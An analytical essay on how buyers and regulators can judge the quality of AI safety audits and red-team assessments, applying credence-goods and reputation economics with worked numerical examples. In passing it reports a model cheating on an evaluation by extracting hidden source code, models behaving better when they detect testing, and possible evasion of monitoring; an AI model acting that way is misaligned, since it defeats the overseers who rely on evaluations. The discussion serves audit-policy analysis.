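# Quality verification in markets for AI safety audits and red-team assessments

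## What is sold, who pays and who relies on it

In an AI safety audit, an outside body (the auditor) examines an AI system or the company that builds it. The auditor tries to establish whether the system can do serious harm and whether the company's precautions work. The company (the auditee) is usually a developer of large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and it usually arranges the audit itself. Customers, insurers, investors and regulators (the relying parties) then act on the result, but few of them could repeat the work or tell whether the auditor did it well.

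The vocabulary is unsettled. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "verification" to mean confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power was used to train a model. "Evaluation" means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it, and an "assessment" is either or both. They reserve "audit" for a systematic examination by a qualified party with deep access to non-public information. They note that most third-party assessment today relies on public information and public products, so much of it does not meet this definition. In ordinary use, "audit" covers at least four services.

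### What the developer receives

A capability test measures what a model can do, usually in a field where skill is dangerous, such as hacking or biology. The auditor sets the model tasks, scores the answers and sends the developer the scores with an opinion on what they imply. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a prominent nonprofit auditor, did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). It worked through an API, which lets outside programs send requests to a model. OpenAI supplied the finished model, a "railfree" version (one without the usual guardrails) and the raw text of the model's reasoning. METR measured the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human.

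The model cheated often, in one task by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR published both figures and said neither was robust. It relied instead on OpenAI's own benchmark scores and the long-run trend to conclude that the model did not reach the level that OpenAI defines as critical for AI self-improvement. A worse auditor could have published only the 11.3-hour figure without readers knowing that anything was missing.

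Short deadlines also make audits less accurate, mostly by causing auditors to underestimate what a model can do, because they have little time to find the right prompts and tools. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test its model Astra. It got four and reduced the scope of its work. According to the voluntary standard under which SecureBio disclosed this, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

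A red-team assessment is an invited attack in which people or programs try to make an AI system behave harmfully or break its safeguards. The developer receives a description of the attacks that worked, ideally detailed enough to fix the weaknesses, and often an attack success rate, the share of attempts that count as successful under a chosen scoring rule. The target can be something other than the model itself. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents (programs that act over many steps without a person directing each one). METR later ran a similar exercise at OpenAI with Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit.

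A red-team assessment is easy to do badly. The team can make only fifty attempts to find a fault that shows up once in a thousand. It can reuse tricks that circulated online last year and that the developer has already blocked. It can test a version of the model that differs from the one on sale. The developer can also set a scope that leaves out the main risk, for example by asking for a search for rude language in a system that gives medical advice. Each of these shortcuts makes a clean result (a test that found no failure) more likely, so a poor assessment tends to produce a more favorable report than a thorough one.

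Some developers write their own reports on a model's risks, and the product is an outsider's critique of the report. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, with access to the unredacted text and other materials. It agreed with the main conclusion, that the risk of the model substantially enabling a catastrophe through misaligned actions (ones that go against the developer's intentions) was "very low but not negligible". But it found several of the supporting claims weak, and it thought Anthropic's tests for misalignment might have missed problems, because a model can behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. A bad reviewer would read only the redacted text, or accept whatever evidence the developer chose to include, and then repeat the developer's conclusion as its own.

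An audit of a whole organisation takes in what a model test leaves out: how well the company guards its models against theft, how staff use unreleased models, who has the authority to stop a launch. Brundage and colleagues argue for this wider view partly because a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a step in that direction, a Frontier Risk Report for which its researchers had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information on how the four companies use them. What the customer of an organisational audit gets is an opinion on its practices, with recommendations. The typical bad version is a checkbox exercise, in which the auditor confirms that a policy exists and never finds out whether anyone follows it. (Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for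 audits, and they place the best current practice on the lowest.)

Buck, of Redwood Research, distinguishes between generating facts and analysing evidence. Capability tests and red-teaming produce new facts, while a review like METR's weighs facts that others, mostly the developer, have produced. Buck thinks the two probably require very different skills, finds it odd that papers such as *Frontier AI Auditing* conflate them, and doubts whether one organisation should do both. The distinction also matters to anyone relying on a report, because the report can fail through bad measurement or bad judgement, and checking for one reveals little about the other.

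All four services depend on what the developer lets the auditor see. With black-box access, the auditor sees only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box access adds the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the training data or other internal workings. METR's access in its test of GPT-5.6 Sol fell between the two, since it included the model's raw reasoning text, which reveals more than the answers but much less than the weights. For an audit of an organisation, access also includes governance records and interviews with staff.

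One working attack in black-box testing proves that a fault exists, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that there is no fault. METR wrote that ordinary pre-release testing cannot determine whether models are merely learning to evade the developer's monitoring, because answering that requires deep access to internal systems.

### Who pays

Under the auditee-pays model, the developer selects and pays its own evaluator. Anthropic announced such an arrangement in September 2026, with staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to work inside Anthropic as embedded evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it will fund Accenture's work directly, that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or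 government sources. NPR points out that Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in large companies, and that the two firms' press releases did not address the possible conflict of interest.

The worry about this arrangement is simple enough. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC that auditors who depend on the developers for revenue have an incentive to "start rubber-stamping stuff". (Fathom promotes a rival scheme of government-licensed auditors and helped to draft language for a bill on it, so he is not a neutral witness. He could still be right.)

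METR tries to avoid the problem by relying mainly on donations. It states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses "significant free tokens" from them (tokens are the units of text by which developers meter the use of their models). In one of its reports, quoted by NPR, METR conceded that this free use, along with its work with unreleased models, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR still depends on developers to a good degree, because a developer that dislikes a report can decline to share its next model, and an auditor cannot get unreleased models anywhere else.

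The sector is tiny compared with the companies it examines. The leading developers have raised tens of billions of dollars and employ thousands of people, while Freedman puts the sector at a few dozen organisations worldwide. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC. Commitments can cover several years, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. It had 20 in early 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. Vals AI, a for-profit startup that builds tests of how models perform on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round.

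Money may no longer be METR's biggest constraint. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers.

### Who relies on the report

In a hypothetical case, a hospital wants an AI system that reads patient records and drafts discharge instructions, including drug doses. Its purchasing committee consists of a doctor, a lawyer and an IT manager, none of whom has ever attacked a language model. The developer gives them a red-team report from an outside firm. The firm made 300 attempts to get the system to reveal another patient's record or recommend a dangerous dose, and none succeeded. The firm tested the system in March, the developer updated the model in May, and the hospital signs the contract in June.

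The committee can check that the firm exists and wrote the report, and it can read the date and the figure of 300 attacks. It cannot tell whether specialists made 300 different attacks or a junior employee reworded ten attacks thirty times each. It also doesn't know what the May update changed, or whether the developer had used another firm first and withheld that firm's report. The page the committee is holding could have come from a deep audit, which is expensive and would find serious faults, or from a shallow audit, which is cheap and misses them.

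The developer paid for the audit, and it may have wanted either to find faults, which are cheaper to fix before an incident than after one, or to get a pass because hospitals ask for one. Both motives can exist in the same company, one in the security team and the other in sales. The hospital uses the report but has no contract with the audit firm. It did not choose the scope or set the number of attempts, and the firm probably has no obligation to answer its questions. The hospital's insurer is one step further removed from the audit, and the hospital's patients are further removed than the insurer.

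The developer and outside readers may get different documents. After METR and Redwood attacked OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer of 2026, OpenAI received a full 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. A developer that wants the truth loses nothing by this arrangement, but outside readers have to take the auditor's word.

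Buck calls it "evidence-laundering" when an auditor's public conclusion rests on facts that the report does not state. Buck does not mean the term as an insult, because the practice lets a developer show an auditor things that it would never publish. But readers must then rely entirely on their trust in the auditor, and auditors themselves warn against relying on them too heavily. METR, for example, tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. It said that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information. It therefore asked readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

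### Why the buyer cannot judge the work

Economists classify goods by when the buyer can judge their quality. A coat is a search good because the buyer can inspect it in the shop. A restaurant meal is an experience good because the diner can judge it only after paying for it and eating it. The buyer of a credence good cannot judge it even afterwards. For example, a driver whose car runs again after a repair still does not know whether it needed the new part. Most goods have some features of each class.

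How well a developer can judge the quality of an AI audit depends on what the auditor found. If the red team hands over a working attack, the developer can run it and watch the safeguard fail, so that part of the report is close to an experience good. A clean result, which is the kind that helps sell a system, gives the developer nothing to run, so the developer can judge the quality of the work little better than the hospital can.

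The hospital learns little about the audit's quality by waiting, because the harms in question are rare. Suppose its yearly chance of a serious incident is 1% if the audit was deep and the developer fixed what it found, and 5% if the audit was shallow. (These numbers are also invented.) The committee starts out thinking the two cases equally likely. A year without an incident has a 99% chance of happening in the good case and a 95% chance in the bad one. After such a year, Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, raises the probability that the audit was deep from 50% to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95), or about 51%. Ten years without an incident would raise it to about 60%, but no hospital will run the same AI system for that long.

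A period without incidents is some evidence of safety when many people use the same system. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. With so many users, a common fault would probably have appeared by then, but the lack of incidents is much weaker evidence against a fault that needs an unusual trigger.

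The system also changes after the test. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks" as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it. If a firm tests a hospital's system in March, the developer updates it in May, and it recommends a fatal dose in November, the firm can truthfully say that it tested the March version. Nobody can easily tell whether the firm missed the fault or the update introduced it, so even a disaster may not reveal that the audit was shallow.

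An AI auditor may also not know how good its own work was. A mechanic generally knows whether a part needed replacing, and the standard economic model of credence goods assumes that the seller has this kind of knowledge. AI evaluation is too new a science to guarantee it. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. The problem is worse when a model can detect that it is being tested. An honest and skilled red team can then finish its 300 attempts, find nothing, and be unable to say whether the system is safe or behaved well only because of the test.

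## The economic model of a service the buyer cannot judge

The economic theory of hidden quality starts with *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which describes a used-car market where sellers know how good each car is and buyers know only the average. Good cars and bad ones ("lemons") sell at the same price because buyers cannot tell them apart. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. The average quality of the cars still for sale falls, so buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars drop out too.

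Akerlof worked out a case in which this process leaves no market at all. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. But at a price p, owners sell only the cars that are worth p or less to them. The average quality on offer is therefore p/2, which is worth three-quarters of p to a buyer, so nobody will pay p. Akerlof argued that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest trade it prevents as well as what cheats take from their customers.

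Developers who buy audits face a version of this problem. A hospital that cannot tell a deep audit from a shallow one will give a developer the same credit for either. A developer that pays for a deep audit improves the reputation of audited systems in general, and most of that benefit goes to its competitors.

Unlike a car buyer, who soon learns whether the car is a lemon, an audit client may never find out how hard the auditor worked. The auditor also decides how hard to work after the client has signed the contract, whereas a car is good or bad before it is sold. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, named such services credence goods, with car repair as a typical example. In these markets the seller also tells the customer what to buy. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, quote Darby and Karni's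 explanation that prescribing more work brings in more money but makes the customer more likely to go elsewhere, so a dishonest firm pads the job until it expects no profit from padding it further.

By 2006 economists had written many models of credence goods, and models that seemed similar often gave contradictory results. Dulleck and Kerschbamer built one small model and reproduced most of the earlier results by removing its assumptions one at a time.

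### Three ways to cheat

In this model the customer has either a minor problem or a serious one and does not know which. A cheap treatment fixes only the minor problem, while an expensive treatment fixes either. The expert finds out which problem the customer has, recommends a treatment, provides one and sends a bill. For audits, the customer is a developer whose system has either ordinary faults, which a shallow audit will find, or well-hidden ones, which only a deep audit will find. (Assume for now that the developer wants to find and fix them.)

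Under-provision means that the customer needs the expensive service but gets the cheap one. Suppose the hospital's discharge system recommends a fatal dose only when a patient takes two particular drugs together. An auditor who tries a few dozen standard attacks and reports no problems has under-provided.

Over-provision is the reverse, where the seller provides an expensive service to a customer who needed only the cheap one. An auditor might persuade a shop to buy eight weeks of white-box testing for a chatbot that only gives the shop's opening hours. The chatbot works afterwards, as it would have after two days of testing, so the shop never learns that it wasted its money. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.

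Overcharging means billing for the expensive service after providing the cheap one. An auditor might charge for 300 attacks written by medical specialists when a script generated them all. If the cheap service was enough, the customer loses money but no work is wasted. Overcharging can still do wider damage later if customers stop buying because they fear it.

A dishonest expert chooses among these according to what the customer can see. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that an expert who can overcharge undetected has no reason to over-provide, since billing for eight weeks of work is more profitable when the expert doesn't do all eight.

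### What keeps the expert honest

Dulleck and Kerschbamer make four main assumptions. Under homogeneity, all customers have the same chance of a serious problem and put the same value on a cure. Under commitment, a customer who has heard an expert's recommendation must accept treatment from that expert. Under verifiability, an expert who has provided the cheap service cannot charge for the expensive one. Under liability, an expert cannot provide the cheap service to a customer who needs the expensive one. If homogeneity and commitment hold, along with either liability or verifiability, the market eliminates fraud at no cost.

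Liability does this by making the expert do enough work. The customer still cannot see what the expert did, so the expert always charges the higher of the two posted prices. Customers expect that and compare experts on the higher price alone, so it is in effect a flat fee. The expert then bears the cost of any unnecessary work, and so does the expensive job only when the cheap one is not enough.

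Verifiability works through the margins, meaning the price of each service minus its cost. An expert will always recommend the service with the higher margin, and has no reason to lie only when the margins are equal. The model assumes that an indifferent expert is honest. Customers can work out an expert's incentives from the price list, so an expert who posts unequal margins loses customers to one who posts equal margins. Dulleck and Kerschbamer see something like this in garages that set a standard time for each job and charge the same hourly rate for all of them. An auditor who bills every kind of work at one day rate, and can prove how many days the team worked, would come close to equal margins.

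They also admit that equal margins are hard to achieve in practice, because few people would pay a mechanic the same profit on a fuse as on a new engine. In the meantime, they advise choosing an expert with a long queue. An expert with no spare time only needs to earn the same per hour on each job, which is easier to arrange.

With both liability and verifiability, the expert can neither under-provide nor overcharge, and the market works as long as the expensive service does not carry a higher margin than the cheap one. With neither, every expert does the cheap job and charges for the expensive one. Customers expect this and pay only what the cheap job is worth to them. If that doesn't cover the cost of the cheap job, the market disappears. Dulleck and Kerschbamer compare this case to Akerlof's lemons, except that the hidden element is the seller's action.

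The other two assumptions matter less for audits. Without homogeneity, an expert with market power can give honest advice to some customers and a cruder service to others. *Too Much or Too Little?* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Konovalov, 2023) shows that whether the error is over-provision or under-provision depends on how customers differ. It is over-provision if they differ mainly in the expected cost of serving them properly. In the 2006 model, competition between experts removes the problem. Without commitment, customers can seek second opinions. If experts are liable but their work is not verifiable, some then specialise in cheap jobs and send serious cases elsewhere, so customers with serious problems pay for two diagnoses.

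### The numbers, read as audits

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) assigns numerical values to this model to test it in a laboratory. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) uses the same values to simulate a market of AI agents, in which four experts compete for four customers and prices are whole numbers.

In the model applied to audits, a solved problem is worth 10 to the developer. A shallow audit costs the auditor 2 and a deep one costs 6. Half of all developers need a deep audit. A developer that stays out of the market keeps 1.6, and an auditor without clients earns nothing.

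With no rule in place, every auditor does a shallow audit and charges the higher posted price. Competition pushes that price down to 3, the lowest whole number that leaves a profit. The developer has a 50% chance of getting 10 and pays 3 either way, so it gains 2 on average. The auditor gains 1, and the total surplus is 3.

With liability, the auditor performs a deep audit half the time, so an audit costs it 4 on average. Competition sets the flat fee at 5. The auditor always solves the developer's problem, so the developer keeps 5, the auditor keeps 1, and the total surplus is 6.

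With verifiability, a shallow audit is priced at 3 and a deep one at 7, with a margin of 1 on each. The developer pays 5 on average and keeps 5. An auditor who always performed deep audits at 7 would leave the developer with only 3, and one who always performed shallow audits at 3 would leave it with 2, so neither would attract any clients.

| Rule | What the auditor does | Price | Developer keeps | Auditor keeps | Surplus |
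|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always shallow | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Liability | Whatever the system needs | 5 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Verifiability | Whatever the system needs | 3 or 7 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The developer gets the whole gain from either rule. The auditor earns 1 in every row, so competing auditors have no financial reason to campaign for liability or to make their own work easier to inspect.

Without competition, most of the gain from liability or verifiability goes to the seller. In the baseline of Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, each buyer faces a single seller, who can also keep 1.6 by not trading. With no rule, the buyer will pay at most 3, which would leave the seller 1, so there is no trade. With liability, the seller charges 8 and keeps 4, while the buyer keeps 2. Verifiability gives the same split, with prices of 6 and 10. AI auditing probably includes markets with and without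 much competition. Dozens of organisations can run a routine red-team assessment, but very few have the staff and the developers' trust needed to examine an unreleased model, and those few could charge more for their credibility.

The market without rules is also fragile, because the developer keeps 2 by buying a shallow audit and 1.6 by staying out. If 55% of developers needed the deep audit instead of 50%, a developer who bought a shallow audit at a price of 3 would keep only 1.5 on average, so nobody would buy one. Under liability, all developers would still buy audits.

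### An auditor has to look before knowing how hard to look

The expert in this model diagnoses the problem perfectly. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention in a footnote that experts may differ in ability and that customers may be unable to see how much effort goes into a diagnosis, but they leave both problems out because neither is specific to credence goods. Both problems are central to audits, because an audit is itself a diagnosis. A mechanic can find out that a car needs a new engine without fitting one, but an auditor often cannot know that a system has well-hidden faults without doing most of the deep audit.

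This weakens the result for verifiability. Under equal margins, the auditor earns 1 whichever audit the system gets. If finding out which audit it needs costs the auditor anything, and nobody can see whether the auditor tried, the auditor earns more by guessing. In the extreme case, only a deep audit can show whether a deep audit was necessary, so the systems cannot be sorted and must all get deep audits or all get shallow ones. Deep audits for all at a price of 7 leave the developer 3 and the auditor 1, for a total surplus of 4. That is more than the 3 in a market without rules, but well below 6.

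Liability has the same effect. An auditor who does a shallow audit without knowing what the system needs spends 2 and has a 50% chance of owing 10, for an expected cost of 7. A deep audit costs 6, so a liable auditor always does a deep one, as long as every missed fault is eventually discovered.

*Doing Less for More* (2025) adds diagnostic errors to a credence-goods model and separates under-provision by mistake from under-provision by fraud. More errors lead to more cheating when the market's "ethical level" is low (roughly, when honest experts are in the minority). They lead to less cheating when almost all experts are honest, because customers trust recommendations less and opportunistic experts respond by recommending more truthfully. In the same model, limited ability can partly excuse an expert from liability. An AI auditor could easily use that excuse, since nobody yet knows how much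 a competent red team should find.

### When nobody learns whether the audit worked

In the 2006 model, a customer who needed the expensive repair and got the cheap one finds out, because the car still doesn't run. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter note that other economists use "credence good" for cases where buyers know what they want but observe neither what they get nor the benefit from it, as with organic food or tuna caught without harming dolphins. The hospital, which wants a deep audit and learns little by waiting, is closer to these buyers.

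This change weakens liability most, because someone has to notice a failure before anyone can make the auditor pay for it. Consider a developer that needs the deep audit. Doing a shallow one instead saves the auditor 4. If every missed fault came to light and the auditor had to pay the developer's loss of 10, cheating would lose money. But if only one missed fault in twenty comes to light, the expected payment is 0.5 and cheating is very profitable. Damages would have to be at least 80, eight times the developer's loss, to deter cheating, and a small audit firm may not have that much money.

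Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe a similar problem with ordinary repairs. A badly repaired machine may run for a while, so the repairer has to remain liable for some time. The longer the liability lasts, the more likely the machine is to break for an unrelated reason, and an owner who expects full compensation has less reason to look after it. Frequent model updates make it even harder to tell whether an AI auditor is to blame for a later failure. A developer that could recover all its losses from the auditor might also monitor its system less carefully.

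In theory, verifiability can work for audits even if nobody sees the outcome, because it requires only a price list and proof of which service the auditor provided. Proof is the harder requirement to meet. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite the old advice to ask the mechanic for the replaced part, but they concede that it helps only customers who can identify the part and tell that it came from their own car. An auditor's equivalent is a full log of the attacks, which the hospital's purchasing committee would need its own expert to read. Verifiability suits audits better than liability in theory, but in laboratory experiments it did little to keep people honest, while liability worked well.

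The prediction that auditors do shallow work when no rule stops them also holds, but the prediction about prices does not. In the model, customers pay only 3 because they know the expert's costs and therefore expect a shallow job. Dulleck and Kerschbamer call customers' knowledge of costs "obviously a very strong assumption". A developer that wrongly believed it was buying a deep audit might pay 7 for a shallow one, losing 2 on average while the auditor kept 5. A car owner in that position would eventually notice that the car still didn't run, but a developer with a clean report would see no such sign and could overpay for years. Akerlof's market collapses because buyers are suspicious. If buyers never learn enough to become suspicious, a market can continue with high prices and bad work.

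### When the payer would prefer a clean report

So far we have assumed that the developer wants the fault found. Now suppose it wants a clean report to show the hospital, and that such a report is worth 10 to it however good the audit was. A shallow audit priced at 3 leaves the developer with a gain of 7. A deep audit priced at 7 leaves a gain of at most 3, and half the time it finds a serious fault that delays the sale.

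Giving this developer the power to verify the auditor's work makes things worse, if anything, since the developer can then make sure it gets the shallow audit it wants. Equal margins don't help either. They leave the auditor indifferent between the two audits, so it does the one the client prefers. Making the auditor liable to the developer is also useless if the developer would never sue over a fault it hoped nobody would find.

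Both remedies can work again if the relying party holds them. If the hospital could see how deep the audit was and refused to buy on the basis of a shallow one, a shallow report would be worth nothing to the developer, who would do better to buy the deep audit. Letting the hospital sue the auditor would have a similar effect, within the limits already described. The 2006 result therefore holds for audits only if someone who wants the truth can check the work or collect damages, and under the auditee-pays model that person is usually not the client.

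The most likely kind of cheating changes too. A developer that wants a cheap pass will resist unnecessary work and padded bills, so the main danger is under-provision. Second opinions also lose their value as a check. In the 2006 model, a customer looks for another expert to avoid paying too much, but a developer that wants a clean report can look for a more lenient auditor and discard the first report.

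Dulleck and Kerschbamer discuss a similar case in medical insurance. They suggest that insurers may have an interest in colluding with doctors to under-treat some expensive patients, as long as nobody can prove it, but they note that their model leaves out such incentives.

### Harm to people outside the contract

The model includes only the gains and losses of the customer and the expert. Suppose each serious fault that an audit misses does 90 worth of harm to the hospital's patients. Half of all systems have such a fault, so with shallow audits the average harm to patients is 45, compared with a surplus of 3 for the developer and the auditor.

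In the original model, a market in shallow work is poor but better than no market. That may no longer be true here, because whether bad audits are worse than none depends on how much people rely on them. If the hospital would have refused to use the system without a report, the shallow audit has put a dangerous system into use, and it would have been better if the audit market had collapsed. If the hospital would have bought the system anyway, the shallow audit still does a little good by catching ordinary faults.

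A deep audit costs 4 more than a shallow one. If only the developer's 10 counts, and nobody can tell in advance what a system needs, the extra cost is worth paying when the chance of a serious fault is above 40%. Including the patients' 90 lowers that threshold to 4%. Most of the extra deep audits this justifies would find nothing serious and would count as over-provision in the model, but they would still be a good use of money. Competition won't produce them because auditors compete to please their clients, and the patients are not clients.

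Third parties also change the case for monitoring auditors. *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets* (Hu and Lei, 2023) models a single expert who sets the prices, publicly chooses a test and then reports the result. The expert's credibility is the probability that someone is monitoring the expert, in which case the report has to be true. Otherwise the expert can report anything, and the client cannot tell which case applies. Once credibility is high enough, the expert chooses a fully revealing test and sets prices that leave the client no surplus. Further monitoring raises the expert's profit but doesn't benefit the client, because the expert charges more for a more believable report.

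Hu and Lei also consider prices set from outside, for example by a regulator. In that case, more monitoring does not improve the client's best possible outcome, and total welfare is highest when the expert has equal margins and discloses everything. Forcing the price down can hurt the client if it discourages the expert from disclosing information.

This suggests that if a regulator requires back-checks (second, independent measurements of a sample of an auditor's work), developers may see little benefit and established auditors may be able to raise their fees. But Hu and Lei, too, count only the gains to the client and the expert. Patients benefit from a true report regardless of who keeps the profit on it, so the fact that the client doesn't gain is a weak argument against checking the auditors.

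## Reputation, certification and disclosure in theory

An auditor who could get away with a shallow audit today may still do a thorough one for fear of losing clients next year. Economists have long thought that this fear can keep sellers honest without courts or inspectors. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, trace the idea to Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workers because customers had to trust them with precious metals.

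### What an honest auditor has to earn

Klein and Leffler assume that no court enforces any promise and that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. Their other assumptions make it as easy as possible for reputation to work. Buyers know what each level of quality costs to produce, and they tell each other about bad purchases at no cost. A firm that cheats one buyer loses all its buyers by the next period and cannot reopen under a new name.

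Even then, firms cheat if the price only just covers the cost of good work, because they have no future profits to lose. The price has to exceed that cost by enough that the future profits from staying honest are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money" that buyers pay.

*Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) also finds that good work must sell above its cost, and adds that the premium repays sellers for building their reputations. In the working-paper version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), a new firm has to sell good work at the price of bad work until buyers learn how good it is. The premium it earns later exactly makes up for that loss.

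The condition for honest work is easy to derive for an auditor who does one audit per period. In the earlier example, a deep audit cost 6 and a shallow one cost 2, so cheating once saves 4. Let δ be the weight the auditor puts on the next period (at δ = 0.9, a profit of 1 next period is worth 0.9 today). Let d be the chance that a shallow audit is discovered before the next contract. If it is, the auditor permanently loses all its clients.

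An honest auditor earns a margin each period, equal to the price minus 6. All the future margins together are worth the margin × δ/(1 − δ) today, and cheating puts them at risk with probability d. Honesty therefore pays if d × margin × δ/(1 − δ) is at least 4. Rearranged and written in general terms, the condition is:

price − deep cost ≥ (deep cost − shallow cost) × (1 − δ) / (δd)

With δ = 0.9 and certain exposure (d = 1), the auditor needs a margin of 0.44, or a price of 6.44. With a 2% chance of exposure (d = 0.02), it needs a margin of about 22, or a price of about 28. These numbers illustrate the formula and are not estimates for real auditors. The 1980 working paper contains the same relationship in different notation. There, the premium is the interest rate times the cost gap. When buyers only sometimes observe the true quality, Shapiro divides the interest rate by the chance that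 they do. His examples of qualities that are hard to detect even after purchase include a safety feature.

The developer in the earlier example would never pay 28, because a solved problem is worth only 10 to it. It can gain 2 by buying a shallow audit for 3, so it will pay at most 8 for a deep one. That leaves the auditor a margin of 2, which is enough to keep it honest only if d is at least 22%. Klein and Leffler allow for this outcome, in which the price that would guarantee good work is more than the work is worth to buyers, so only poor work is on sale.

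In this theory, a buyer who knows the costs should refuse any audit that sells below the honest price, since the auditor would have no reason to do it properly. Competition therefore can't push the price below that level. Klein and Leffler argue that firms instead compete the profits away by spending on things they could not resell if they lost their customers, such as an expensive sign. Buyers who do not know the costs can treat this spending as evidence that the firm has a lot to lose. A hospital's purchasing committee does not know an auditor's costs, so it could use this evidence, though the auditor's work would be better evidence than an expensive office.

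### Why rare disasters make reputation weak

For AI audits, d is probably small because several things have to happen before anyone notices a shallow audit. Suppose half of all systems have a serious fault, the fault has a 5% chance of causing an incident before the auditor's next contract, and someone traces the incident back to the audit 80% of the time. Multiplying these probabilities gives 2%, the figure used above.

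Discovering shallow audits late is a smaller problem than rarely discovering them. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, shows that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards good work with a lag. But in the 1980 model, the auditor needs a margin of about 2.8 if a shallow audit always comes to light after five periods, compared with 22 if it has a 2% chance of coming to light after one period.

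Incidents also hurt honest auditors. The hospital's yearly incident rate is 5% after a shallow audit and 1% after a deep one. If clients abandoned the auditor after any incident, but only shallow audits led to incidents, the auditor would need a margin of 8.9. The 1% risk after deep audits raises this to about 12, because honest work then reduces the risk of losing clients by less, and an honest auditor keeps its reputation for less time.

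Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, finds that good firms end up with more customers even when customers judge quality imperfectly after using the product. Fewer of their customers leave dissatisfied, and word of mouth brings in others. This mechanism is weaker for AI safety audits, because a developer who receives a clean report is rarely dissatisfied, even if the audit was poor.

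Reputation also depends on the auditor expecting future business. Klein and Leffler point out that it fails completely if everyone knows when a firm will close. The firm will cheat on its last job, so nobody pays extra for that job. The firm then has nothing to lose by cheating on the job before, and so on back to the start. Reputation can survive if the closing date is uncertain, but a low δ raises the margin the auditor needs. At δ = 0.5, which might describe a start-up that is running out of money, that margin is 4 even if exposure is certain. Growth has the opposite effect because a firm that expects more clients has more to lose. This should help auditors while demand for their work is rising.

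A firm's reputation in another industry may not make its AI audits more credible. Rasmusen (2012) extends the Klein and Leffler model to firms with several products and finds that a firm can carry its reputation from one product to another only if it has a monopoly on at least one of them. By that result, a consulting firm with strong competitors in all its other markets would gain no special credibility as an AI auditor.

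The formula suggests two ways to strengthen reputation. The first is to raise d without waiting for a disaster. If an independent team back-checks one audit in four and always recognises a shallow one, d is at least 25% and the margin needed falls to about 1.8, which the developer in the example would pay. The second is to narrow the cost gap. Shapiro shows that a higher minimum standard lowers the premium on good work, because cheating then saves less. If the cheapest legal audit cost 4 instead of 2, the margin needed would halve, though buyers who wanted the cheaper version would lose out. This is a theoretical argument for accrediting auditors, and Brundage and colleagues list oversight of auditors among the requirements for effective auditing. But the model assumes that someone can enforce the minimum, which is much of the difficulty with audits.

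All of this assumes that clients leave an auditor who turns out to be careless. A developer who only wants a clean report might stay, in which case reputation, like liability, depends on the relying parties.

### A certifier can earn more by revealing less

If buyers cannot judge a product, a third party can inspect it and publish the result. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that public audits and certificates encourage AI companies to improve their practices, though they don't claim that markets alone can protect society. The argument depends on how much buyers can learn from a certificate, and a profit-seeking certifier may prefer to reveal very little.

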